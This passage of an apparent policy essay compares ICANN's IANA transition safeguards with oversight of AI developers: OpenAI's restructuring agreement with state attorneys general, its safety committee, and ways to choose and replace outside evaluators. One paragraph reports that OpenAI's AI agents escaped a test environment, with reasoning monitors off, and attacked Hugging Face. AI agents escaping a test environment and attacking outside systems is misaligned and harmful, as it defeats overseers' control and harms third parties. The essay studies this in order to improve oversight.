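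OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later put its commercial work into a company that the nonprofit controlled, and capped what investors could earn. By 2025 it wanted to remove the cap and convert that company into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This change is known as the recapitalisation.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to OpenAI's restructuring because their offices supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held assets in California. A lawsuit from either state could have delayed the plan for months. OpenAI was in a hurry because SoftBank, a large investor, could cut its investment if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

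In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta describes a year-and-a-half investigation, first into OpenAI's original plan and then into a revised one. Meanwhile, critics had petitioned him to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter that it was complying with the law and would continue to do so. It did not address the critics' arguments about the extent of his authority, but it chose to negotiate.

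OpenAI and Bonta's office signed a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. Delaware announced its own Statement of No Objection the next day, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A coalition of critics, Not For Private Gain (2026), counts 20 concessions in the two documents. These are the main terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

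- The new company has the same mission as the nonprofit, which keeps control of it through a special class of shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
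- The company gives the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- Within a year, at least one more director, besides the committee's chair, serves on the nonprofit's board alone.
- The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Senior members of the company meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board are available to do so twice a year.
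- The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, a material cut in its own special rights, or a headquarters outside California.

In return, Bonta agreed not to object, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete.

The memorandum addresses the problem that slowed Work Stream 2 by letting the attorney general keep some leverage after the deal. A court in San Francisco hears disputes, and neither party can end the agreement without the other's consent. OpenAI must pay for the experts who help the attorney general review a notice, and the 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts.

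But the notice gives Bonta no veto, so if he disliked a proposed change, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. His strongest threat was to block the recapitalisation. That threat lost most of its force once the recapitalisation was complete, because a court would hesitate to undo it after new investors had bought shares. The public also has a weaker position than ICANN's community obtained. Critics could petition and publish, but only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, and a later attorney general could agree to end it.

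### What OpenAI had done a year later

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board on 9 September 2026. This met the term with the clearest deadline, about six weeks before the year was up. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published at the first anniversary, accepts that the appointment satisfied the memorandum but calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards. Delaware had likewise asked for at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. If the states had wanted a more independent board, they should have asked for more such directors while they could still object.

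The Safety and Security Committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and that its requests for information had ended up delaying models in many other cases. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging, but points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant or why the committee wanted more time.

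OpenAI describes the Foundation as both well funded and in charge. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, put the value of the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion when the recapitalisation closed (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). In March 2026 he described how it was starting to use its resources (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). The Foundation also stresses that the safety committee belongs to its own board rather than the company's.

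The critics' main complaint is that the committee lacks staff. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain published five indicators to watch, including whether the nonprofit would get people and money to oversee the company. By September 2026, the coalition could see new staff for grants and general operations, but no public sign of anyone hired to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. This looks as bad for the Foundation as for the company, because the memorandum lets the nonprofit make the final decision on what it reasonably needs, so it could have insisted on staff.

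The term about considering only the mission is the hardest to check. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain lists several warnings that the company had missed. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. The software that monitors the models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", promised stronger safeguards and put the committee in charge of overseeing its investigation.

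The coalition thinks these events raise doubts about whether OpenAI followed the mission-only rule. They may, but the rule applies to directors, and employees seem to have made most of the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which of those decisions the committee had a right to approve. A director's reasons are also hard to prove, and a hasty decision could come from poor judgement as easily as from a wish to please investors.

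Two other complaints fall largely outside the memorandum. The first is that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, since April 2025, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. The states secured a committee that can stop a release, but they did not require OpenAI to keep the framework current. The second is that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, as Fortune (2026) found. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission, but the memorandum protects the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a change to a tax form would not by itself break the agreement.

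The first annual report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked that it cover eight subjects, including the committee's staff, its use of its powers and its part in the events before the attack. OpenAI can satisfy the memorandum with much less, because the memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress. It also doesn't require anyone to publish what happens at the meetings with the attorney general.

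Like ICANN, OpenAI has so far met its duties that had deadlines and left more doubt about those that didn't. The difference is that Bonta waived none of his other rights. He sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, under a law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Where else an AI institution needs someone's consent

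Few AI developers will give an attorney general the same opportunity to intervene. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares similar promises to benefit humanity from three of them. Google DeepMind's comes from its website, OpenAI's from its charter and Anthropic's from its certificate of incorporation. Of the three, only OpenAI began as a charity and so had charitable assets for a state to protect.

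A share offering is the nearest comparable moment. OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for one by June 2026 (AP, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, can delay an offering until the company's disclosures are adequate, but it does not judge whether the company is serving its mission. Large investors can refuse to buy, but they are more likely to ask for fewer limits on profit than for more. California has less leverage than it did in 2025, because an offering triggers the 21-day notice only if it involves one of the listed changes, such as a loss of the nonprofit's special rights.

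Information is therefore the most realistic thing to win from an offering. The SEC could press OpenAI to explain in its prospectus how the safety committee's powers work and whether they survive the sale, since investors need to know who can halt a product. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks expensive lawsuits, so a prospectus is more reliable than a voluntary report.

A legislature could give a regulator leverage by requiring AI developers to hold a licence, especially one that expires. A regulator can set the conditions of a permanent licence only once, whereas a developer with a three-year licence has to return for renewal, as ICANN had to return to NTIA. Even then, a regulator may not dare to refuse a company whose models run in hospitals and banks. The regulator would therefore benefit from having smaller penalties available, such as a shorter renewal or a limit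 on new releases.

A government that buys from a developer has leverage if the contract is large enough to matter to the developer and another supplier could do the work. It could require outside testing as a condition of payment. But an army or a police force may want fewer restrictions on a model, and could use the same leverage to get them. The public takes no part in that negotiation, and secrecy may prevent it from learning the terms.

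Recognition of a standards body comes closest to the IANA case, because the institution that wants something from the government is itself an overseer. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the law, but only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard. A government that recognises a private AI oversight body could likewise first insist on open membership, secure funding and an appeals process. The government has the most leverage before developers have built their testing around the body's standards. Afterwards, withdrawing recognition would disrupt every company that relied on them, so the body would have less reason to fear it. Recognition that expired after a few years would help, but only if the government had another body to turn to.

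## Being able to replace the operator

The designers of the transition wanted the users of the registries to inherit NTIA's power to choose another operator. They called this separability, the ability to move a function to another operator without breaking the service. The numbers and protocol parameters communities can do this by ending an agreement with ICANN. The names community has to follow a long procedure that requires three approvals from ICANN's own board.

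### Communities with their own agreements

The IETF's agreement with ICANN, RFC 2860, dates from 2000, and either side can cancel it with six months' notice. ICANN (2026) still links to it, along with a newer agreement from 2025, in a description of how the two organisations work together. The five regional address registries signed their own service agreement with ICANN in 2016. ICANN has PTI do the work for both the IETF and the registries.

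If the IETF became unhappy with ICANN, it could choose another organisation, give notice and transfer the registry to it without having to persuade ICANN's board. The IETF would keep its own rules, and the new operator could start from a copy of the registry, which is public.

The IETF would lose some experience in the move. ICANN's staff write IETF drafts, chair working groups and serve as designated experts, who review requests for new protocol values. Many were active in the IETF long before ICANN hired them. Some might carry on as volunteers, but a new operator would need time to build a similar team.

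The numbers community is in an even better position. The function has only five direct customers, and all of them run large registries of their own, so they could probably do the work jointly if they had to.

### Why the names community could not simply leave

ICANN's founders planned for it to contain three policy bodies, one each for domain names, addresses and protocols. *The last third*, an essay by the research group Internet Governance Project, reposted by Domaining Africa, describes how this plan failed between 1999 and 2002. The engineers and the address registries already had their own organisations and never merged them into ICANN. The IETF, the engineers' organisation, stayed out almost completely, and ICANN's protocol body disbanded. The address registries did not sign a memorandum with ICANN until 2004.

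Domain names had no independent policy body, so ICANN did the policy work itself, and that work grew until it cost more than $100 million a year. The IANA functions became a small part of a large policy organisation. When the transition began, the names community had no organisation outside ICANN that could sign a contract on its behalf. ICANN was also the operator, so if the community had relied on ICANN to hire the operator, ICANN would have had to decide whether to replace itself.

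The names working group first proposed that a small outside company, nicknamed Contract Co., hold the contract. It would have taken instructions from two committees, one of the service's customers and one drawn from the wider community, and could have replaced ICANN if ICANN did the work badly. The essay calls this design a bit odd, but better than giving ICANN a permanent monopoly. It preferred to split ICANN into a policy organisation and a fully independent IANA, each with its own board. The policy organisation would have hired IANA by contract, much as the engineers and address registries hired ICANN.

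The community adopted neither plan. Contract Co. would have had almost nothing to do in a normal year, yet somebody would have had to fund it, choose its directors and prevent a hostile group from taking it over. So it would have needed the same kind of accountability that the community was struggling to build for ICANN. An independent IANA would have had a clearer purpose but would have had to find its own money, staff and legal protection while NTIA's contract was running out.

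PTI is a compromise between these plans and leaving everything inside ICANN. It has its own board and budget and does the names work under a contract, so there is at least a defined job that someone else could take over. But ICANN controls PTI as its only legal member.

The names community's lawyers tried to limit this control. Sidley's *Draft ICANN Bylaws* (2016) barred ICANN from giving up its membership of PTI, or disposing of PTI's assets outside ordinary business, if the Empowered Community rejected the move. The draft exempted a separation that had gone through the full procedure.

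Because PTI stayed under ICANN, the names community could protect itself only by gaining power over ICANN's board. The names part of the combined plan, ICG's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal*, therefore depended on the accountability reforms.

### From a first complaint to a new operator

Suppose PTI keeps missing its deadlines for changes to the root zone, so that the operators of country domains wait weeks to replace a failed server. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, six steps lead from that complaint to a new operator:

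1. **The customers try to fix the problem.** The Customer Standing Committee has two members from generic domain registries, two from country domain registries and a liaison from PTI. It follows the remedial procedures in PTI's contract. If these fail, it can refer the matter to the supporting organisations for generic and country domains, but it cannot open a special review itself.
2. **Two councils open a special review.** The supporting organisations study what the committee did, consult ICANN's other groups and may ask for public comments. The council of each organisation then has to approve the review by a supermajority. For the country domain council this means two-thirds, unless its own procedures define it differently.
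3. **A review team investigates.** It has 12 voting members, five of whom come from the registries for generic and country domains. The rest represent registrars, business and noncommercial users, governments, individual Internet users and the two technical committees. The team seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a majority of all its members. After public comment on a draft, it can recommend that ICANN begin a separation.
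4. **ICANN sets up a separation working group.** Both councils must agree by supermajority. The public may comment, ICANN's board must approve, and the Empowered Community may reject the board's approval.
5. **The working group proposes a solution.** It can recommend a tender, a reorganisation of PTI or no action at all. A tender needs the same approvals as the working group did in step 4.
6. **The working group chooses an operator.** It runs the tender in consultation with ICANN. Anyone can bid, including PTI. The group recommends a winner, and that recommendation needs the same approvals again before ICANN acts on it.

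Each council therefore has to reach a supermajority four times, and the board has to approve three times. If either council changes its mind along the way, PTI keeps the work.

The bylaws make it difficult for the board to block a separation. Once both councils have approved the working group, the board can refuse only by a two-thirds vote, and it must consult the councils. The board has 45 days to decide. If it refuses or does nothing, ICANN must hold a community forum within 21 days, after which the directors have another 45 days to reconsider. They can still refuse after these 111 days. The NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*, a guide from the joint body of the address registries, lists the power to make the board review such a refusal, but not a power to overrule it.

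The board can refuse a smaller remedy more easily. If a review team proposes only a change to PTI's contract, the directors can reject it without a two-thirds vote by letting the 45 days pass. The community can still demand a forum, but the designers clearly worried more about a board that protected PTI from replacement than about one that resisted small improvements.

A regular review team can also recommend a separation, even if no one has complained. ICANN had to convene the first regular review by October 2018 and another at least every five years. ICANN lengthened this cycle in 2026 by counting the five years from when the previous team submits its final report, rather than from when it convenes, according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026). If a review takes 18 months, the next is due six and a half years after that review began.

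Reviews of the customer committee's effectiveness will also take place every five years instead of three. The Empowered Community approved the changes, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). The changes save volunteers some work and don't alter the review teams' powers, but a slow decline in PTI's service could go on longer before a full review.

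### Who owns the name "IANA"

A new operator would need the IANA name as well as the registry data. Engineers look for the registries at iana.org, and Internet standards refer them to IANA. If ICANN owned the name and lost the job of running the registries, it could keep the website, and the new operator would have to persuade everyone to look somewhere else.

ICANN owned this property before the transition. *IANA Intellectual Property* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026) lists trademarks in "IANA", the full name and the logo, and the domains iana.org, iana.com and iana.net. The numbers community wanted someone other than the operator to own them. In August 2015, Sidley compared ICANN, PTI and an independent trust as possible owners, and tested each against five problems, including insolvency and a change of operator. A trust was the most complicated option, but it would keep the name away from the operator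 and its creditors. ICANN's board agreed to give up ownership, provided ICANN kept day-to-day control of iana.org for as long as it or PTI did the work.

The communities chose the IETF Trust, which already looked after the IETF's intellectual property. The Trust had ties to one of the three communities, so the communities used contracts to give the other two a say. Five agreements took effect with the transition. One created the Community Coordination Group (CCG), with three members from each community.

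The trust must consult the CCG about the property and get its written approval before licensing the name to a new operator. Each community can also order the trust to end the licence for that community's function. If the trust breaks the agreement, it has 60 days to fix the breach. If it doesn't, 90 days of talks and 90 days of mediation follow, after which the trust must transfer the property to an owner the CCG chooses. It could therefore take eight months to remove the name from a bad owner.

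The names community again had no legal body that could sign, so ICANN signed for it. This put ICANN on both sides of the arrangement, because it also needed the trust's permission to use the name. Sidley pointed out the conflict at the time.

### The 2026 complaint

In April 2026, Crépin-Leblond, writing in a personal capacity, told the chair of ICANN's board that this arrangement had broken down. Most seriously, he believes the trust transferred the IANA property without the CCG's approval to a Delaware corporation that the IETF community had set up in December 2022 to succeed the trust. When people noticed the problem, the corporation licensed the property back to the trust instead of returning it, and the same person apparently signed for both sides.

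He also alleges that the CCG never held a proper first meeting in its ten years, and so never adopted the voting rules that its founding agreement required. In February 2026, the parties received drafts of five contracts that would replace the trust with the corporation. Crépin-Leblond wants ICANN to refuse to sign them and to have independent lawyers investigate. He objects that the 2016 safeguards were designed for a trust, whose trustees have strict duties under trust law, and that nobody has studied whether those safeguards would work for a corporation, which can merge or dissolve.

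He presents these as concerns to investigate, not as legal findings. *ALAC Position on the Proposed Amendment to IETF IPMC Bylaws* supports the charge about approval. In it, ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee also complained that the trust had assigned the property without first getting the CCG's approval. But the committee supported the transfer itself, as long as everyone agreed on the corporation's bylaws.

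The CCG did discuss how to respond. In emails from December 2025, one member proposed a letter that would consent to the transfer, confirm that the old agreements still applied and express "displeasure with the process". Two others replied that they had no objections or were ready to approve. In *Amended IPMC Bylaws are in Effect*, Christopher Wilkinson (2025) asked for more time and a properly prepared meeting in January. The group could not find a time that week when all nine members could meet.

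A person who had signed the original trust agreement in 2005 replied to the *ALAC Position* that, as far as he could see, the trust did not need the CCG's approval. He had reread the agreement and found no mention of IANA. Crépin-Leblond relies on a different document, the trust's agreement with the three communities, and quotes a clause that forbids the trust to "sell, lease (as lessor), transfer or otherwise dispose of" the property. If the trust did transfer it, Crépin-Leblond seems to have the better argument.

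ICANN published the complaint on 24 April 2026, and its list of letters showed no reply by mid-July. A year earlier, in a comment on the second regular review, Crépin-Leblond had warned ICANN that these agreements received less scrutiny than PTI did.

PTI can still use the name, and nobody claims that the dispute has affected the registries. But in a separation, the CCG would have to approve a licence for the new operator, and without voting rules its members might first have to argue about how to decide. Acting for the names community, ICANN can still refuse to sign the new contracts until someone fixes these problems. After it signs, the community will have much less influence over the corporation.

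### Is the threat credible?

No community has replaced its operator since 2016. This may mean that the threat of replacement works, that PTI would have done a good job anyway, or that nobody believes the threat. PTI's good record fits all three explanations. NTIA influenced ICANN for years without moving the contract, so a community can benefit from a threat without carrying it out.

The threat to replace the operator, PTI, works only if PTI believes its customers would be better off leaving. Suppose slow service costs the domain registries $2 million a year, and moving the work would cost them $15 million. They would gain from moving only if they expected the slow service to last more than seven and a half years. If PTI began to corrupt entries in the root zone, at a cost of $50 million a year, the move would pay for itself in under four months. With these invented figures, PTI would have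 good reason to take the threat seriously if it caused a disaster, but almost none if its service were just mediocre. Its customers therefore depend on published performance figures and the customer committee for most everyday problems.

The engineers' and address registries' threat to replace the operator is quite believable because they make the decision themselves, own the policy, and can move a public database fairly cheaply.

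The names community's threat is weaker, mainly because of ICANN's role. ICANN's board has to approve the dismissal of PTI, its own affiliate, and the registries in the two councils may hesitate to fight an organisation they deal with on many other matters. PTI also depends on ICANN for shared resources and support, as the budget rules in the bylaws show, so a new operator could not take it over as a self-contained office. There may also be no suitable newcomer, since NTIA found none in its 2011 tender and no rival has gained experience of the work since.

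The names community does benefit from the other communities' freedom to replace the operator. If PTI became careless with names, the engineers and address registries would have good reason to worry about their own registries.

The names community would learn more from a rehearsal than from another review. ICANN could give another organisation a copy of the database and some past requests, and let it process them for a week without changing the live system. The community would see what a newcomer finds difficult, and at least one outside organisation would have some practice.

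### Which AI tasks could move

Some of an AI oversight body's jobs would be much easier to hand to a successor than others. A mission-bound developer does other jobs that could hardly be transferred at all.

| Task or asset | What a successor would need | Could it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of AI incidents | The data in a common format, the database's name and permission to see confidential reports | Yes, fairly easily |
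| Accrediting auditors | The criteria, the list of accredited firms and recognition by those who rely on it | Yes |
| Testing models | Test materials, computing power and access to the model and its safeguards | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
| Auditing a developer | Expert staff, access to internal records and the last auditor's notes | Yes, but the new auditor would have to learn a lot again |
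| Model weights | The developer's consent or a court order, secure storage and many chips | Hardly ever |
| Staff knowledge | Experts who agree to change employer | Nobody can order it |
| Control of training | The developer's engineers, code, data and chips | Only with the company itself |

Keeping incident records is the closest match to IANA's work, because an operator receives a report, checks that it is complete and adds it to a database. To make the database easy to move, the people who set it up could, from the start, put its name and domain under a separate owner, store regular copies with a second organisation and ask everyone who files a confidential report to agree that a successor may read it. Without that permission, a new operator might inherit only the public part of the database. The owner of the name would also need a supervisory group that meets at least once a year, because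 the CCG's troubles show how easily people neglect a power they never use.

Accreditation could move to a new operator for a similar reason, provided that someone other than the operator writes the criteria. If the operator also decides what makes a good auditor, its replacement might reach different decisions about the same firms.

A government that loses confidence in an evaluator can replace it only if the new evaluator also gets access to the model. If the developer has promised access only to the first evaluator, it could refuse the second or admit it on worse terms. The developer should therefore promise access to whichever evaluator the government appoints, not to a named organisation. The new evaluator might use different methods, which would make its results hard to compare with earlier ones, so both evaluators should test at least one model before the first one leaves.

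A developer's own work is harder to transfer to a new operator. A court could in principle order a company to hand over its weights, but the recipient would need enough chips to run them, and every extra copy gives thieves another target. The employees who know why a model behaves as it does may refuse to work for the recipient. The company also makes decisions about training every day, and no outsider could take over those decisions without taking over the company. The option of transferring the work therefore does little to keep a mission-bound developer to its mission, so whoever enforces the mission needs the power to replace the directors instead.

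### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator

The power to replace an external evaluator protects the public only if the developer under examination does not hold it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls on its most capable models, and an internal team checks that they work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

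The accord is voluntary. Business Standard points out that it does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe one way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator. In an ordinary contract, the company also pays the evaluator and can decline to renew. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will have a large part in deciding what the evaluators check. An evaluator that depends on six possible customers, all of whom talk to one another, has a strong reason to avoid becoming known as difficult.

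The board committee could reduce this problem by hiring the evaluator itself. US law already requires something similar for financial audits. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. If the company changes auditors, it has to tell the SEC within four business days and disclose recent disagreements. AI companies could adopt both rules without waiting for a new law. The evaluator would still not be fully independent, since directors also care about the company's success, but the company would find it harder to dismiss a critical evaluator quietly.

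Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Someone who is there every week can notice a rushed decision that would never appear in a test result. However, working inside the company also makes the evaluator harder to replace, because much of what she learns is in her head and in confidential files. She may also come to see the company's problems as her colleagues there do. Because the pledge is voluntary, the company can withdraw her access unless it gives up that power in a contract.

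Such a contract could let an outside body choose the evaluators, require several months' notice before the company ends their access, and let them publish a statement when they leave. Two organisations could serve overlapping terms, so that one always knows the company well while the other is fairly new to it. The company could provide the money in advance, through a fund it cannot cut off during a dispute.

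State legislators have tried to put some of these powers in public hands. The spring 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits, so they would have had a reason to seek it. The attorney general could also have withdrawn a designation, for example if an organisation lost its independence from the industry. This would have improved on the accord because a public official would have decided who was fit to be an evaluator, and the evaluator's position would have expired. But developers could still have picked the most lenient certifier unless the attorney general noticed and acted.

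The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 was more modest. It would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report misconduct by them. A register like this helps customers avoid dishonest auditors, but a developer can still choose an honest one who is undemanding.

A developer that must have outside audits, as in Illinois's SB 315, cannot avoid scrutiny by having no auditor, but it can still choose a lenient one if it makes the appointment. A state could prevent this by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or poor work, but the state would decide whether to replace the auditor. The state would also need a second qualified firm ready to take over, which may be difficult while so few organisations can examine the most advanced models.

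## A fixed list of powers for the community

Replacing PTI would leave ICANN's board in charge of the money, the bylaws and the choice of the next operator, so the designers of the transition gave the Empowered Community powers over the board. The community has since approved several changes to ICANN's rules, but it has never rejected a budget or recalled the board.

ICANN's bylaws give the community nine powers:

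1. Appoint and remove individual directors, except ICANN's president.
2. Recall the whole board, again except the president.
3. Reject ICANN's budget, the budget for the IANA functions, and ICANN's operating and strategic plans.
4. Reject changes to the standard bylaws.
5. Approve or block changes to the fundamental bylaws and the articles of incorporation, and any sale of substantially all of ICANN's assets.
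6. Reject certain decisions about how PTI is governed.
7. Make the board look again at its refusal of a recommendation from a review of the names work or from the separation process.
8. Ask ICANN to reconsider a decision, or begin mediation or an independent review.
9. Enforce these powers, if necessary in court.

The fundamental bylaws are the ones that protect the 2016 settlement, including the rules for the Empowered Community itself.

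ICANN's short guide *What are the Empowered Community powers* (2017) lists a different ninth item, the rights of inspection and investigation. Any one of the five groups can ask to inspect ICANN's records. Three together can start an independent investigation of a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement, according to an unsigned analysis by BTW Media.

### A legal body with almost nothing in it

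ICANN has no legal members, because its board resisted that design in 2015 and the community accepted the status of designator instead. The Empowered Community, a separate nonprofit association under California law made up of the five groups, is ICANN's only designator. That status gives it its power over the board.

The association appoints 15 of the 16 voting directors, and the president is the 16th. The appointments are a formality because the association must accept the people other bodies nominate. A Nominating Committee drawn from across the community picks eight, the three supporting organisations pick two each, and the At-Large community picks one.

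The power to remove directors is more substantial. Before taking a seat, each of the 15 directors signs a letter accepting that the community can remove them at any time and for any reason. The letter also contains a resignation that takes effect as soon as the community gives notice of the removal. A removed director would therefore have little to contest in court.

If ICANN ignored a valid decision, the association could sue. ICANN has agreed not to argue that the association lacks legal personhood. In a case about removing directors, ICANN also cannot insist that the community try internal procedures first.

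In other respects the association barely exists. It may not own property or employ anyone, its official address is ICANN's own head office, and anything it does outside the list has no effect. Five representatives handle the paperwork, but they can act only as their groups instruct them. These limits stop the association from growing into a second ICANN. They also leave it without money for lawyers, so the groups would have to find some before they went to court. (ICANN pays if the community starts an independent review.)

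### Rejecting a budget in 70 days

In 2026, the period for challenging ICANN's new budget began on 11 May. Suppose the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which speaks for individual Internet users, had thought the budget cut a vital service too deeply. The deadlines in the bylaws would have produced this timetable:

- **Petition, by 1 June.** An individual asks one of the five groups to object, under that group's own rules. The group has until 21 days after the notice to accept. Its objection must rest on a significant issue that somebody raised during public comment on the draft budget.
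- **Consultation, by 8 June.** The group asks the other four for support. If none of them gives it within seven days, the challenge ends.
- **Forum, by 29 June.** ICANN holds a public discussion, with directors and the chief financial officer there to answer questions. The forum cannot decide anything, but the groups behind the petition can withdraw it if the board satisfies them.
- **Decision, by 20 July.** Each group supports the petition, objects to it or abstains, and silence counts as abstention. The community rejects the budget if at least four groups support the petition and no more than one objects.

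By 20 July, ICANN's new financial year would have started almost three weeks earlier. The bylaws allow for this with a caretaker budget, which keeps the organisation running until the board approves a replacement budget. The public comment rule protects the board from surprise objections, but it also prevents a group from later raising a problem it overlooked in the draft.

Nobody used this procedure in 2026. Wheeler, writing for the staff who support the community, recorded in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (2026) that the deadline passed without a petition against either budget.

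### How many groups have to agree

Recalling the whole board takes the same final vote as rejecting a budget, but a recall is harder to bring to a vote because three groups have to back the petition before ICANN holds a forum.

| Decision | Groups needed to reach a forum | Final vote among the five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | None | At least 3 for, at most 1 against |
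| Reject a change to a standard bylaw | 2 | At least 3 for, at most 1 against |
| Remove a director picked by the Nominating Committee | 2 | At least 3 for, at most 1 against |
| Reject a budget | 2 | At least 4 for, at most 1 against |
| Recall the whole board | 3 | At least 4 for, at most 1 against |

If one of the five groups nominated a director, that group can remove the director by a three-quarters majority, and the other four have no vote.

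A recall forum must include at least one in-person meeting. If the recall succeeds, the community has to name interim directors at the same time, so that ICANN is never without a board. The interim directors can serve for up to 120 days while the nominating bodies choose successors.

When a decision needs support from four of the five groups, the limit on objections adds nothing, since only one group is left to object. Abstentions matter much more, because two are enough to block a recall of the board. The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) abstained even on the uncontroversial bylaw changes of July 2026. If it abstained on a recall, all four other groups would have to support the recall.

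One of those four is the Address Supporting Organization, through which the five regional address registries take part in ICANN. According to the NRO, its representative acts only by consensus of all five registries. So if governments stayed out of a dispute, a single registry could block the removal of the whole board by withholding its agreement.

There is a good case for a high threshold. Recalling 15 directors at once could unsettle an organisation that networks everywhere depend on, and BTW Media points out that a single interest would struggle to capture several such different groups at the same time. But the rule protects a bad board as much as it protects a good one under attack from a faction.

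### What the community has approved

In 2017, the community used its power to approve bylaw changes for the first time. ICANN's board wanted to move complaints about its decisions from an overworked committee to a new one, which required changing a fundamental bylaw, and all five groups agreed. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*, a page collecting several of the site's reports on the community, calls the vote largely symbolic, a test of the procedure on a change nobody opposed.

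In 2023 and again in July 2026, the groups approved changes to the rules for reviewing and separating the IANA functions. The 2026 changes lengthened the review cycles and let members of the Customer Standing Committee send alternates to its meetings. The committee has four members and needs all of them for a quorum, so one absence could stop it from doing business.

The board approved the 2026 changes at the start of May, after public comment, and notified the community on 11 May. The five groups held their forum a month later at ICANN's meeting in Seville, and the transcript (ICANN, 2026) shows little disagreement. One participant asked whether alternates might rotate too often. A staff lawyer replied that the committee's charter could deal with that, since it is easier to amend than the bylaws. The groups then had 21 days to vote, and four supported the changes.

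These approvals were easy, but the community could have blocked the changes. If fewer than three groups had voted in favour, the changes would have failed, even if the board wanted them.

### Two petitions that nobody joined

ALAC has twice tried to use the community's powers against the board. Both disputes were about ICANN's periodic reviews of its own accountability, its security and its directory of domain holders. These reviews began under a 2009 agreement with NTIA that ICANN could have cancelled, so the community had them written into the bylaws as part of the transition.

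By 2025 the reviews were badly behind schedule. That May, the board decided to keep postponing the next accountability review while ICANN redesigned the whole system. ALAC petitioned the community to demand that the board reconsider, but no other group joined it within the 21 days allowed. The country domain organisation agreed that the delays were a problem but, according to BTW Media, thought the system needed a pause and a rethink before another review began.

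The board went further on 3 May 2026 and approved a bylaw that would let it suspend the reviews for up to 24 months. ALAC calculated in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next accountability review might not report before September 2029, more than nine years after the last one. It accused the board of changing the bylaws to legitimise its failure to follow them. It also complained that the other groups had dismissed its first petition without explanation, a complaint that is unfair at least to the country domain organisation.

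The second petition ended in June 2026, when the seven days for finding a supporter ran out. The address registries had asked their communities for views and received none in favour. The country domain council considered comments from domain managers and declined to support the petition. ALAC had a serious complaint and followed the procedure correctly, but the complaint never reached a public forum.

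The result also depended on the rules for reviews being standard bylaws. A change to a standard bylaw takes effect unless the community rejects it, so this one passed when the other groups didn't respond. If the rules had been fundamental bylaws, at least three groups would have had to vote for the change. An institution that wants to prevent a safeguard from being gradually weakened should therefore require consent for each change that weakens it, rather than rely on somebody to organise an objection in time.

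This episode also counts against CCWG-Accountability's hope in 2015 that the new powers would let the community get later reforms carried out even if ICANN resisted. The board never had to resist, because the community could not agree that it wanted the reviews back on schedule.

### The sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private investment firm, for $1.135 billion. Many charities use .org addresses, and critics feared that a commercial owner would raise prices. The sale needed ICANN's consent.

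On 31 December the address registries asked ICANN for its records on how it would decide, to find out whether they might need to use the community's powers. None of the five groups had publicly made such a request before, according to Domain Incite.

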